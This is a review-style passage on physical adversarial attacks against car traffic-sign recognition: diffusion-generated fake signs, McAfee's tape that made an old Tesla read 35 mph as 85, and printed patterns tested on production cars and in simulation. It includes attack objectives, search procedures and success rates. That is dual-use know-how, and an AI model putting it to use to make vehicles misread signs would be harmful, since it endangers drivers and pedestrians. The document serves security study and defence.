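The pattern in an appearing attack could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker doesn't need to touch a road sign. It has to work from far enough away for the car to react, but a poster that fills much of the image at 5 metres covers far less of it at 25. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by nesting two patterns in one poster, one for long range and one for short range. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) attacked a sign reader based on YOLOv5 and concentrated the search for a pattern on the detector's boxes around the poster.

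Both groups adjusted individual pixels, which produces visible noise and can make a pattern less effective against models other than the one used to compute it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the 2019 patterns from Zhao's group by pasting them into street photographs. YOLO v3, the model used to compute the patterns, reported a stop sign in 98.6 per cent of the images, while seven other detectors did so in 0.5 to 20.4 per cent.

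*Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no search. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which makes a picture matching a written description by removing random noise in steps. The researchers asked for a stop sign but changed the features by which people recognise one, with prompts such as "blue stop sign" or "stop sign with 'hello' on it". Detectors often still reported a stop sign. When the researchers changed the colour, shape, text and pattern together, five detectors still found stop signs in 6 to 32 per cent of the pictures on average, depending on the image generator.

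The likely explanation is that the generator adds some of the faint, non-robust features that detectors associate with the words "stop sign". To test this, the group trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to suppress such features. The first classifier was 15 percentage points less accurate on the altered stop signs than on ordinary generated ones, and the second was 31 points less accurate. The second classifier's larger drop supports the explanation, though the researchers did not consider it conclusive.

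They also asked 82 people whether they saw a stop sign. For pictures from one generator in which only the text was different, 7 per cent said yes, while detectors found a stop sign in 88 per cent of such pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the participants saw only a small selection of the pictures, and even for photographs of real stop signs, only 65 per cent of answers were yes.

Sato and colleagues chose 11 pictures that had scored well on research detectors, mainly YOLOv5. They printed them on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11 appeared on the car's display as stop signs. The pictures were not designed for Tesla's model, so this is clear evidence that the attack can transfer from one model to another. But the effect was unreliable when the distance changed, and the researchers did not consider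 it an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

### How DiffSign guides the image generator

The pictures in the Tesla test came from a generator that had no feedback from a detector. Ma and colleagues added that feedback in a method called DiffSign. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a ghost that a car will take for a stop sign. The prompt describes a stop sign with a ghost painted on it, and the generator produces a first picture from random noise. The method then repeats four steps:

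1. A detector, YOLOv5, examines the picture. If it finds the target sign, the program crops the picture to that area, so that later changes affect the main object and not the background.
2. The program varies the angle and other properties of the picture and pastes it into a street scene.
3. It calculates how far the picture is from fooling the detector and how well it matches the description "with a ghost painted on it", which leaves out the words "stop sign".
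4. It adjusts the generator's inputs, including the initial noise, to reduce both errors, and generates a new picture.

The third step reduces L = L_s + λ·L_d, where λ sets the balance between the two errors. The detection error L_d uses only the boxes that overlap the pasted picture most. For each box, the program subtracts the target sign's score from the detector's threshold and squares the result. It then averages the squares over the boxes. A score above the threshold adds nothing, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.2 adds 0.09 and a score of 0.6 adds zero.

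The similarity error L_s is one minus the similarity between the picture and the shortened description, as measured by CLIP, a network that represents pictures and texts as lists of numbers that can be compared. A recognisable ghost lowers L_s, but features that make the picture look like a stop sign to people do not.

Ma and colleagues removed each part in turn. Without L_d, the digital success rate for stop signs fell to 0.9 per cent. Without L_s, it was 88.6 per cent, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", which defeats the purpose. The generator also represented Chinese speed limit signs poorly, and success on them was only 14.6 per cent when generation started from random noise. Starting from a picture of a real sign raised the figure to 82.5 per cent.

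### DiffSign posters, viewers and cars

For the physical tests, the group printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at various angles and in different light. Across all conditions, YOLOv5 reported the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames, but the rate varied widely between signs. Posters for a 5 km/h limit succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of frames both by day and at night. Stop-sign posters succeeded in 85.4 per cent in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night.

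The posters also transferred well to six other detectors, which detected a stop sign in 64 to 100 per cent of frames in sunshine and from straight ahead. The group then compared the methods in digital tests on eight detectors and asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign and whether such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | Average success on eight detectors | People who saw a real sign | People who found it likely in daily life |
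|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 17.0% | 21% | 12% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | Not tested | Not reported | 14% |
| Method of Sato and colleagues, without the word "STOP" | 15.3% | 26% | 18% |
| Method of Sato and colleagues, with the word "STOP" | 45.8% | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 82.7% | 21% | 41% |
| Unaltered sign | Not applicable | 90% | Not reported |

One in five people still took the DiffSign pictures for a real sign, and most did not expect to see such a picture in daily life. The pictures are less conspicuous than the noisy posters but still noticeable. The participants were looking at pictures, not driving, so the survey can't show how many drivers would notice a poster at the roadside.

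Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past posters, ten times for each combination of car, sign and position. They withheld the brands to protect the manufacturers during disclosure. The posters imitated a 5 km/h limit sign and, in tests of one car, a children-crossing sign. Some stood directly ahead and others to the side. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs. Sign memory helps an attacker because the car keeps a false sign after a brief detection, just as it keeps a real one. The researchers moved each car away between runs to clear its memory.

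This is much stronger evidence of an effect on real cars than the Tesla test, because the cars were moving and the runs were repeated. Still, the tests covered only two cars, and success meant a sign appearing on a display. The group tested braking only in simulation, where a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Patterns made with the earlier methods never caused a stop, partly because the simulated car detected them too late.

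Defences that look for suspicious patches worked poorly against the DiffSign pictures because they resemble ordinary ones. NutNet, a defence that masks areas unlike normal images, cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of real signs. With another defence, NAPGuard, the detector still found 97 per cent of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

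Ma and colleagues consider checks on a sign's text more promising. When they removed the word "STOP" from generated signs, only 19 per cent of people recognised a stop sign, but the attack succeeded against the detector in 82 per cent of cases. A detector that gave more weight to the text would force an attacker to include it, which would make people more likely to take the picture for a real sign.

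## The taped speed-limit sign that sped up a Tesla

The posters and night-time patches that researchers tested on production cars in 2025 changed what the cars displayed, but an older experiment also changed a car's speed. In February 2020, the security company McAfee announced that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign had made a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph.

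### From computed stickers to one strip of tape

The work took 18 months. According to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the researchers first repeated published attacks on classifiers, including the sticker method of Eykholt's group. They computed stickers that made a webcam-based classifier mistake a stop sign for an "Added Lane" sign. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team turned to speed limits, which some cars also used in other functions.

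The laboratory classifier recognised an unaltered 35 mph sign with about 96 per cent confidence, and it still classified the sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or put stickers in random places. Computed sticker patterns made it misread the sign as 45 mph, and one of these patterns also fooled three standard image networks.

The team then tried its stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both had a camera system from the Israeli supplier Mobileye, built around its EyeQ3 chip. In this black-box test, a set of four stickers fooled the camera almost immediately, but the car displayed 85 mph instead of the 45 mph of the laboratory examples. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop, but it persisted even with a single strip of electrical tape, about two inches (5 centimetres) long, that extended the middle stroke of the 3.

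The single strip suggests that the camera simply misread a 3 that had come to look more like an 8. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that computed patterns transfer from a surrogate model to a production car, although the four stickers alone would have looked like a clear case of it. But the result also means that an attacker might need only tape, without a surrogate model or printer.

### What the cruise control did

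McAfee's researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that cruise control could take its set speed from Speed Assist, a function introduced in 2014 that determined the speed limit. A colleague owned a Tesla with both functions, and the team filmed a test. *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes the car rolling slowly as "85" appears on the instrument display. The driver then switches on cruise control, and the car accelerates at once.

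The driver braked at about 50 mph, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*, so the video does not show the car reaching 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but 50 mph is the difference between the true speed limit and the false one.

McAfee found the effect only in the first version of Tesla's cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on after the camera had misread the sign. FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) reports that Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, could not explain why the order mattered because Tesla's software was proprietary. On this account, a Tesla already cruising at a speed its driver had chosen would not have sped up at the sign.

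McAfee wrote that the car sped up autonomously, which is a slight overstatement, because the driver had double-tapped to make the car adopt the detected limit. Still, a driver who does so near a 35 mph sign expects the car to settle at 35. The car could also speed up only if there was no slower traffic ahead.

Some current systems require less driver input. A sign altered to show a lower number could slow a Ford on cruise control without a double tap, though the car would then go too slowly instead of too fast.

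### How often the tape worked, and on which cars

McAfee tested a Model X 125 times over four days with various arrangements of stickers and tape. The Register reports that the team tried the single strip 43 times and that the camera read 85 mph 25 times, or 58 per cent. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the camera did not always misread the sign while the car was moving, but that whenever it did, cruise control adopted the wrong speed. The cruise control therefore made no further check that could have stopped the error.

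Only older Teslas had this combination of hardware and software. Tesla used the EyeQ3 from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that roughly 50,000 cars were vulnerable. Owners could not upgrade them to the later hardware.

McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not appear to fool it. The result is encouraging, but McAfee called this testing "very limited", so it gives little evidence of how much better the newer camera was. McAfee also noted that the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not seem to read traffic signs at all. That is out of date, since a Tesla Model 3 later displayed stop signs in response to generated pictures from Sato's group.

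The tape put far fewer cars at risk than some reports implied. The Register wrote that more than 40 million vehicles had the EyeQ3, but McAfee had given that figure for all Mobileye camera systems. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the EyeQ3 in some models. Stumpf found no evidence that anyone had tried the tape on those cars, and misreading a sign would not have changed their speed unless the manufacturer had linked sign recognition to cruise control.

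### The replies from Tesla and Mobileye

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both thanked McAfee and expressed interest, but neither announced plans to change the cars already on the road. Mobileye said its more recent cameras dealt with such cases. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the issue in that generation of hardware. Tesla did not respond to questions from the magazine or from Beene (2020), *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*.

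Mobileye did not regard tricking the camera as an attack, and its spokesperson argued that the altered sign could fool a person too. Mamiit's *Electrical tape on speed limit signs tricks Tesla vehicles into violations* attributes the same objection to Intel, which owned Mobileye. The spokesperson added that the system was designed to assist a human driver, and that self-driving cars would check their cameras against other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, Mobileye had responded similarly to researchers who projected false signs, maintaining that its system had seen an image of a sign and accepted it, so there was no flaw to exploit.

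### Could the taped sign fool a person?

The photographs count against Mobileye's claim. The tape makes the middle stroke of the 3 longer, but the left side of the digit stays open above and below the stroke, where an 8 is closed. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* judged that no sober, sighted person would misread the sign, and Electrek also thought people would read it correctly. But both were judging a photograph and already knew the right answer, while a driver sees the sign from farther away and only for a few seconds.

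McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but does not report whether they read it as 35 or 85 mph. They could have missed the alteration either way, so this does not establish which limit drivers would see. A proper test would show the sign briefly to drivers at a realistic distance and ask them for the limit.

A rough calculation suggests that most drivers would read the taped sign correctly. Suppose a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view. At 30 metres, a 5-centimetre strip covers only two or three pixels, so a little blur could make an open 3 look like a closed 8. A person with normal eyesight can see details of about 1 centimetre at that distance, which should be enough to notice the gaps. A driver who misread the digit would probably still doubt an 85 mph limit on a road where 35 is normal.

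Mobileye's claim is therefore probably wrong for an attentive driver, though nobody has measured how often a hurried driver would misread the sign. If people do read 35, the tape was an adversarial alteration even though the researchers never touched the car's software, because McAfee chose it by watching which changes kept the camera misreading the sign. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that such weaknesses are dangerous because an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings.

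Mobileye had a stronger argument about the camera's purpose. A speed limit on a display is information for the driver to check, but Tesla's software let the driver turn it into a set speed. This argument shifts some of the responsibility from the camera supplier to the carmaker, but the camera still misread the sign.

### Why digits are a weak point

A stop sign differs from a speed limit sign in shape, colour and wording. Two speed limit signs from the same country usually differ only in their digits, and 35 and 85 differ only in the left half of one digit. Altering a digit is a misreading attack that exploits this similarity. Unlike most stickers in the research, it changes the feature that people use to read the sign.

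Classifiers can misread speed-limit signs that nobody has altered. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that research models frequently misread a "Speed Limit 20" sign as 70. Jalopnik pointed out that rust, wear or stray debris could have the same effect as McAfee's tape.

Training a network to ignore faint patterns would probably do little to defend against a changed digit, because the network has to use the shape of the digits to read the sign. Training it on more images of worn, dirty and partly covered digits would address the problem more directly, and so would using a higher-resolution camera.

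### Computed signs on a test track

Seven months before McAfee's announcement, researchers at the car-electronics supplier Harman had reported another test on a production car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Nir Morgulis and colleagues left the digits readable and spread a computed pattern across the sign. They built on the method from *DARTS* and searched for the pattern δ that made this sum as small as possible:

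c · average over random views t of J( f(t(x + M·δ)), y* ) + max(‖δ‖, δ_min) + g·G

The symbols M, J, f and y* mean the same as in the 2018 sticker formula. The first two terms come from *DARTS*, and δ_min is the size below which the search stops favouring fainter patterns. The weights c and g set how much the first and last terms count.

The new part, G, measures how far the pattern departs from shades of grey. Darkening a pixel equally in red, green and blue adds nothing to G, while changing only the red value adds a penalty. With a large g, the pattern is almost entirely grey smudges, which the researchers thought people might mistake for wear or sun damage. They also generated new random views at every step of the search, whereas *DARTS* reused a fixed set. With 32 views per step, 3,000 steps cover 96,000 views.

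The researchers could not use the car's own sign reader to compute the patterns, and it worked only while the car was moving, so they screened candidates indoors. They showed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to compute the patterns. They counted only views in which this classifier read the unaltered sign correctly. It misread about 100 of the altered signs in more than 90 per cent of those views, and the researchers printed some of these at full size.

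They placed the printed signs among unaltered ones on a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and changing daylight. They recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. The sign reader sometimes reported the true limit and sometimes the attacker's target. It gave no reading for some signs, and sometimes froze for about a minute. The group counted target readings and freezes as successes. By that measure, about 40 per cent of the printed signs worked, and they did so on almost every lap.

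This is better evidence of transfer than McAfee's tape, because the digits were intact and the researchers had no access to the car's model. The result was also consistent from lap to lap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 40 per cent figure covers only signs that had already passed a demanding selection, so a newly computed pattern would succeed less often. It also combines wrong readings with freezes, whose cause the group could not determine. But the group counted ignored signs as failed attacks, although a driver who relied on the display would have missed those limits too. The researchers tested one unnamed car and measured only what its sign reader reported, not whether the car changed speed. They judged by eye how noticeable the patterns were.

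### Altered digits on current cars

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the altered-digit experiment on a current production car. The closest recent studies are Ma and colleagues' work on an appearing attack and the Tsuruoka group's work on a hiding attack. Both show that newer sign readers can still fail, but not whether they would mistake a taped 3 for an 8. McAfee's brief trial with one 2020 vehicle remains the only direct evidence on a camera newer than the EyeQ3.

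## What printed attacks did to four production cars

McAfee's tape and Harman's printed signs each fooled only one kind of sign reader, so neither experiment could show how widely a printed attack works. Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks designed to hide signs on four recent cars. Most of the attacks failed completely, but two of the printed patterns hid a stop sign from one car in every run. The researchers also discovered sign memory, which affects how well a per-frame success rate predicts an attack's effect on a whole car.

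### Four cars and thirty combinations

The researchers borrowed or rented the cars. They name five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson), but one is a decoy they did not test. When they disclosed the weaknesses, they agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the tested cars, which they call C1 to C4. Owners of the five models therefore cannot tell whether theirs is the one that failed, and another laboratory would have to try several cars to repeat the result.

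C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, so Wang's group had five functions to attack. They chose the only three published hiding attacks that had transferred from one model to another in physical tests: stickers that Eykholt's group designed for detectors (2018), and patterns by Zhao's group (2019) and Jia's group (2022). None of these three groups had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. If an attack failed on a car, an imperfect copy could be part of the reason.

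They computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Five functions, three attacks and two surrogates make 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The researchers put up a stop sign or a 25 mph sign where American traffic rules would place it, then drove towards it from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. They repeated each combination three times. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run. These readings almost certainly came from the cameras, because a map was unlikely to include temporary signs on a roof.

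An attack succeeded if the car did not display the correct sign when the driver needed it. The car had to display a stop sign before passing it, and a speed limit sign while passing it. The timing for speed limits was later because C2, C3 and C4 showed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, which is sensible since the limit applies from the sign onwards.

### Two patterns worked on one car

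The table shows how many runs of each attack succeeded, with both surrogates combined. The second column gives the success rate each original paper reported for transfer to a different model.

| Attack | Transfer in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group (2018) | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Zhao's group (2019) | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
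| Jia's group (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs: Eykholt's stickers computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's pattern computed on YOLOv5. The other 28 never worked. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67 per cent of runs, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

Part of that gap arises because Wang's group measured vehicle-level success, whereas the original papers mostly reported per-frame success on research models.

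High transfer between research models was a poor guide to which attack would fool a car. Jia's attack had by far the highest transfer rate in the laboratory, and its designers had also reported success on a production car, but it failed on all four cars here. Eykholt's stickers had the lowest transfer rate but worked on C2.

C2 read the 25 mph sign correctly under every attack but missed the stop sign. Wang's group suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector differently for different signs. Whatever the cause, a result for one sign function does not carry over to another in the same car.

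### How much three runs can show

With three runs per combination, zero successes rule out only true success rates above about 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A pattern that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³). Three successes rule out only true rates below about 37 per cent. Wang's group wrote that it could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because all three runs always gave the same result, but these limits can be calculated from identical results.

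Pooling the failures gives stronger evidence than any one of them alone. The attacks on speed limit signs failed in all 54 runs, which puts their average success rate below about 5 per cent. For C1's stop-sign function, 18 failures put it below about 15 per cent. These limits assume that the runs are independent, but three runs with the same print, car and sunlight may largely repeat one another. Counting each set of three as one trial raises the limits to about 15 and 39 per cent.

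The experiment makes it unlikely that these attacks work on most cars, but it cannot show that any particular car is safe. It is also strong evidence that an attacker can sometimes fool a production car without knowing its model. Even if C2 missed unaltered stop signs 10 per cent of the time, it would miss three in a row by chance only once in a thousand sets of three runs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high, because it includes every car sold by the five brands. The researchers tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand's other models may have different cameras or software.

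The university's announcement was more alarming than the experiment's results. UC Irvine (2025) wrote that stickers on signs can confuse "self-driving vehicles" and cause hazardous operation, such as emergency braking or speeding, but did not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed. The tested cars were ordinary models with driver assistance, and the researchers observed only what appeared on the cars' displays.

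### Cars that remember a sign

The low success rate led the researchers to look at what a car does after it has detected a sign. Ordinary tracking retains an object for a few seconds at most. To test whether the cars stored signs for longer, they parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and hid it. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had been.

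C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was visible for one second and the car then waited 60 seconds. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the place where the sign had been. The three cars that read speed limits showed nothing while they waited, then displayed the limit as they passed the sign's former location, so they must have stored its position as well as its type. C1 did not retain the stop sign in any run.

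This design helps an honest driver when a lorry blocks the view of a sign, and it makes hiding attacks harder.

Wang's group calls sign memory one possible major factor, but it cannot fully explain why so many attacks failed. C1 had no sign memory and still resisted all six patterns, while C2 had it and was the only car that an attack fooled. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patterns did not fool the cars' detectors. The cars' displays do not show what the detector found in each frame, so they cannot confirm either explanation.

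### Measuring success for the whole approach

Against a car with sign memory, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Wang's group turned this difference into two vehicle-level measures. Let t be the shortest time in which the car can register a sign, and v its speed. The approach then consists of stretches of length v·t, each long enough for the car to register the sign once. If a hiding attack succeeds in stretch i with probability hᵢ, it has to succeed in all m stretches, so the probabilities multiply:

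H = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. If it succeeds in stretch i with probability aᵢ, its overall success rate is one minus the product of the failures:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aₘ)

If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five stretches, H is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, and A is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 per cent. Both attacks would score 50 per cent if success were measured per frame.

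The formula for H also suggests that driving at 5 mph made the test hard for the attacker. If a sign comes into view at 30 metres, the approach lasts about 13 seconds at 5 mph but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to register the sign, a pattern that hides it in 80 per cent of one-second stretches would succeed in about 5 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 61 per cent at 30 mph. Some patterns that failed on the roof might therefore work in normal traffic, though motion blur and vibration could weaken them.

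### Why an appearing attack is never harder

The result in the five-stretch example holds more generally. If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate at every distance, and the approach contains at least one full stretch, A is at least as large as H.

Researchers usually measure success in fixed bands of distance, such as 10 to 15 metres, which rarely match the stretches. A band may contain kᵢ stretches, where kᵢ can be a fraction, and an attack with success rate pᵢ in that band contributes pᵢ to the power kᵢ. Let K be the total number of stretches, and give each band the weight wᵢ = kᵢ/K, so that the weights add up to one. Now define two weighted geometric means:

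G = p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … and F = (1 − p₁)^w₁ · (1 − p₂)^w₂ · …

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, G is at most the weighted average of the pᵢ, and F is at most the weighted average of the 1 − pᵢ. Those two averages add up to one, so G + F ≤ 1.

The hiding rate H equals G^K, and the appearing attack's failure rate, 1 − A, equals F^K. Both G and F lie between zero and one, so raising them to a power of one or more cannot increase them. Therefore H + (1 − A) ≤ 1, which means H ≤ A.

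The condition on K matters. If the car has time for only half a stretch and the attack has a 50 per cent success rate, the formulas give 71 per cent for hiding and 29 per cent for appearing. When a sign is in view too briefly for the car to register it, the car will miss it whether it is real or fake.

Both formulas assume that the stretches are independent, which is doubtful because the print, the camera and the weather stay the same throughout an approach. If a pattern fools the detector at 25 metres, it probably has a better than average chance of doing so at 20 metres. In the extreme case, the attack either works in all five stretches or fails in all five. A 50 per cent chance in each stretch then gives 50 per cent overall for both kinds of attack, instead of 3.1 per cent for hiding and 96.9 per cent for appearing. The true figures probably lie in between, so the formulas are likely to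 underestimate the success rate of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks.

At least for whole stretches, the ordering holds even without independence. A hiding attack must work in every stretch, including the first, so H cannot exceed the success rate there. An appearing attack succeeds if it works in the first stretch, so A cannot be lower than that rate.

Wang told UC Irvine that sign memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to create a false stop sign. His group had tested the four cars only with attacks that hide real signs, so his claim about false ones was a prediction. Ma's DiffSign posters had a 97 per cent success rate on two production cars, which is consistent with that prediction.

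### From 56.8 to 6.6 per cent

When Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to older results, the success rate of the 2018 stickers from Eykholt's group fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent on the detector the stickers were made for. The measurements behind those numbers also appear in an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which included filming a reproduction of the stickers beside a real road.

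The table shows how often YOLO v2 missed the sign at each distance. The last column applies the formula to a car travelling at 30 mph that needs half a second to register a sign. A stretch is then 6.7 metres long, so a 5-metre band contains about three-quarters of a stretch.

| Distance | Missed with stickers | Missed without stickers | Factor in the hiding formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 41.8% | 0% | 0.88 |
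| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% | 0.18 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% | 0.34 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% | 0.73 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The average of the second column is 56.8 per cent, but the product of the factors is only 3.9 per cent, mostly because the detector found the sign in nine frames out of ten between 5 and 10 metres. The result would be about 20 per cent if the car needed a full second to register a sign, and practically zero if it needed a tenth of a second. The published 6.6 per cent is an average over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and registration times from 0.05 to 1 second. The exact figure means little because the researchers did not measure how quickly the four cars register a sign, except to find that one second was enough for three of them.

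The third column shows a more basic problem with the 56.8 per cent: it includes frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. YOLO v2 found no unaltered signs beyond 20 metres either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it missed the sign slightly less often with the stickers than without them. Averaged over the same six bands, it missed the unaltered sign in 49.6 per cent of frames, so the stickers added only about 7 percentage points.

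Wang and colleagues calculate that older hiding attacks used in black-box transfer would succeed about 13 per cent of the time at the vehicle level. They find that some refinements which raised the per-frame success rate by more than 20 percentage points added only about one point at the vehicle level.

### Why a missed sign may not become a missed stop

The 2023 study examined what a car would do if its detector missed a stop sign in many frames. The researchers tested five combinations of three attacks and four detectors. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them in each distance range. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and steering and speed controllers.

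The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of frames, depending on the pairing. The car still stopped for the sign in every run.

The distance at which each attack worked explains the results. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The car has to detect the sign before it gets that close, and later detections hardly matter. Zhao's pattern made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 53.1 per cent of all frames, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it 90.4 per cent of the time. A car at 30 mph therefore detected the sign in time to stop.

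The tracker also keeps an object through missed detections, deleting it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames, which was 40 in one of the settings the researchers tried. If the detector has a 90 per cent chance of missing the object in each frame, it has only a 1.5 per cent chance of missing it throughout a given run of 40 frames. At 98 per cent per frame, that chance rises to 45 per cent. Jia, Lu and colleagues, a different team from the one that designed the 2022 attack, had already found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) that attacks on detection needed a success rate of over 98 per cent to affect tracking.

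The simulation may have made the car look more robust than it is, because it deleted each detection independently. Real misses probably come in clusters, for example while the sign is at an awkward angle or in glare. Clustering makes long runs of misses more likely, and the tracker drops the sign only after a long run.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car braking more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, needs about 36 metres to stop, so it must detect the sign much earlier. With this gentler braking, the original version of Jia's 2022 attack made the car overrun the stop line in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker, but it never did so with hard braking.

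### An attack designed for the braking distance

The researchers then used the same reasoning to improve the attacks. Their new method, SysAdv, changed two things about the simulated views used to search for a pattern.

The earlier methods gave equal weight to every size of sign in the image. But as a car approaches a sign, the sign appears small in many more frames than it appears large. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at a steady speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears around 20 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears around 40. SysAdv weights the views accordingly.

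SysAdv's other change was to leave out distances that do not affect whether the car stops and concentrate on the range between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find an unaltered sign. The table shows how often the simulated car overran the stop line with the new patterns. It never did so with the original patterns in the same tests, which assumed hard braking. The researchers omitted speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

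| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, YOLO v2 | 100% | Omitted | Omitted |
| Jia's group, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | Omitted |
| Jia's group, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average was about 70 per cent. The weighting alone gave about 20 per cent, and the range alone about 28 per cent. The patterns worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

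The per-frame rates would not have predicted such a large effect, because it depended on where the misses fell. For the attack on YOLO v5, the share of missed frames rose from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, and the share of runs in which the car overran the line at 35 mph rose from zero to 100 per cent. Eykholt's original stickers had a higher share of missed frames, 71.2 per cent, but caused no violations.

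This also shows a weakness in how the four-car study judged stop signs. It counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. With the SysAdv pattern, YOLO v5 found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, so the hiding formula gives a success rate of zero. But at 35 mph the simulated car overran the line in all ten runs, because it needed 20 metres to stop. For a car that brakes for stop signs, the formula should cover only the part of the approach where the car still has room to stop. Sign memory would help such a car only if it could register the sign from a few early detections.

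In the SysAdv tests, the attacker had full knowledge of each detector, and the stops and violations happened only in a simulator. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues does not establish whether the patterns would work on a commercial system, and the four-car tests used the older attacks. Many production cars also display stop signs but do not brake for them.

Other researchers have since tested complete driving systems for the same reason. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to test attacks on physical vehicles that react to what their cameras see. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues attacked three publicly available driving programs in a simulator, using patches computed with full knowledge of the programs' neural networks. Patches meant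 to stop the car often worked on more than one program, but those meant to steer it off course had to be tailored to each program because the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning could overrule the network.

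## False lane lines on the road surface

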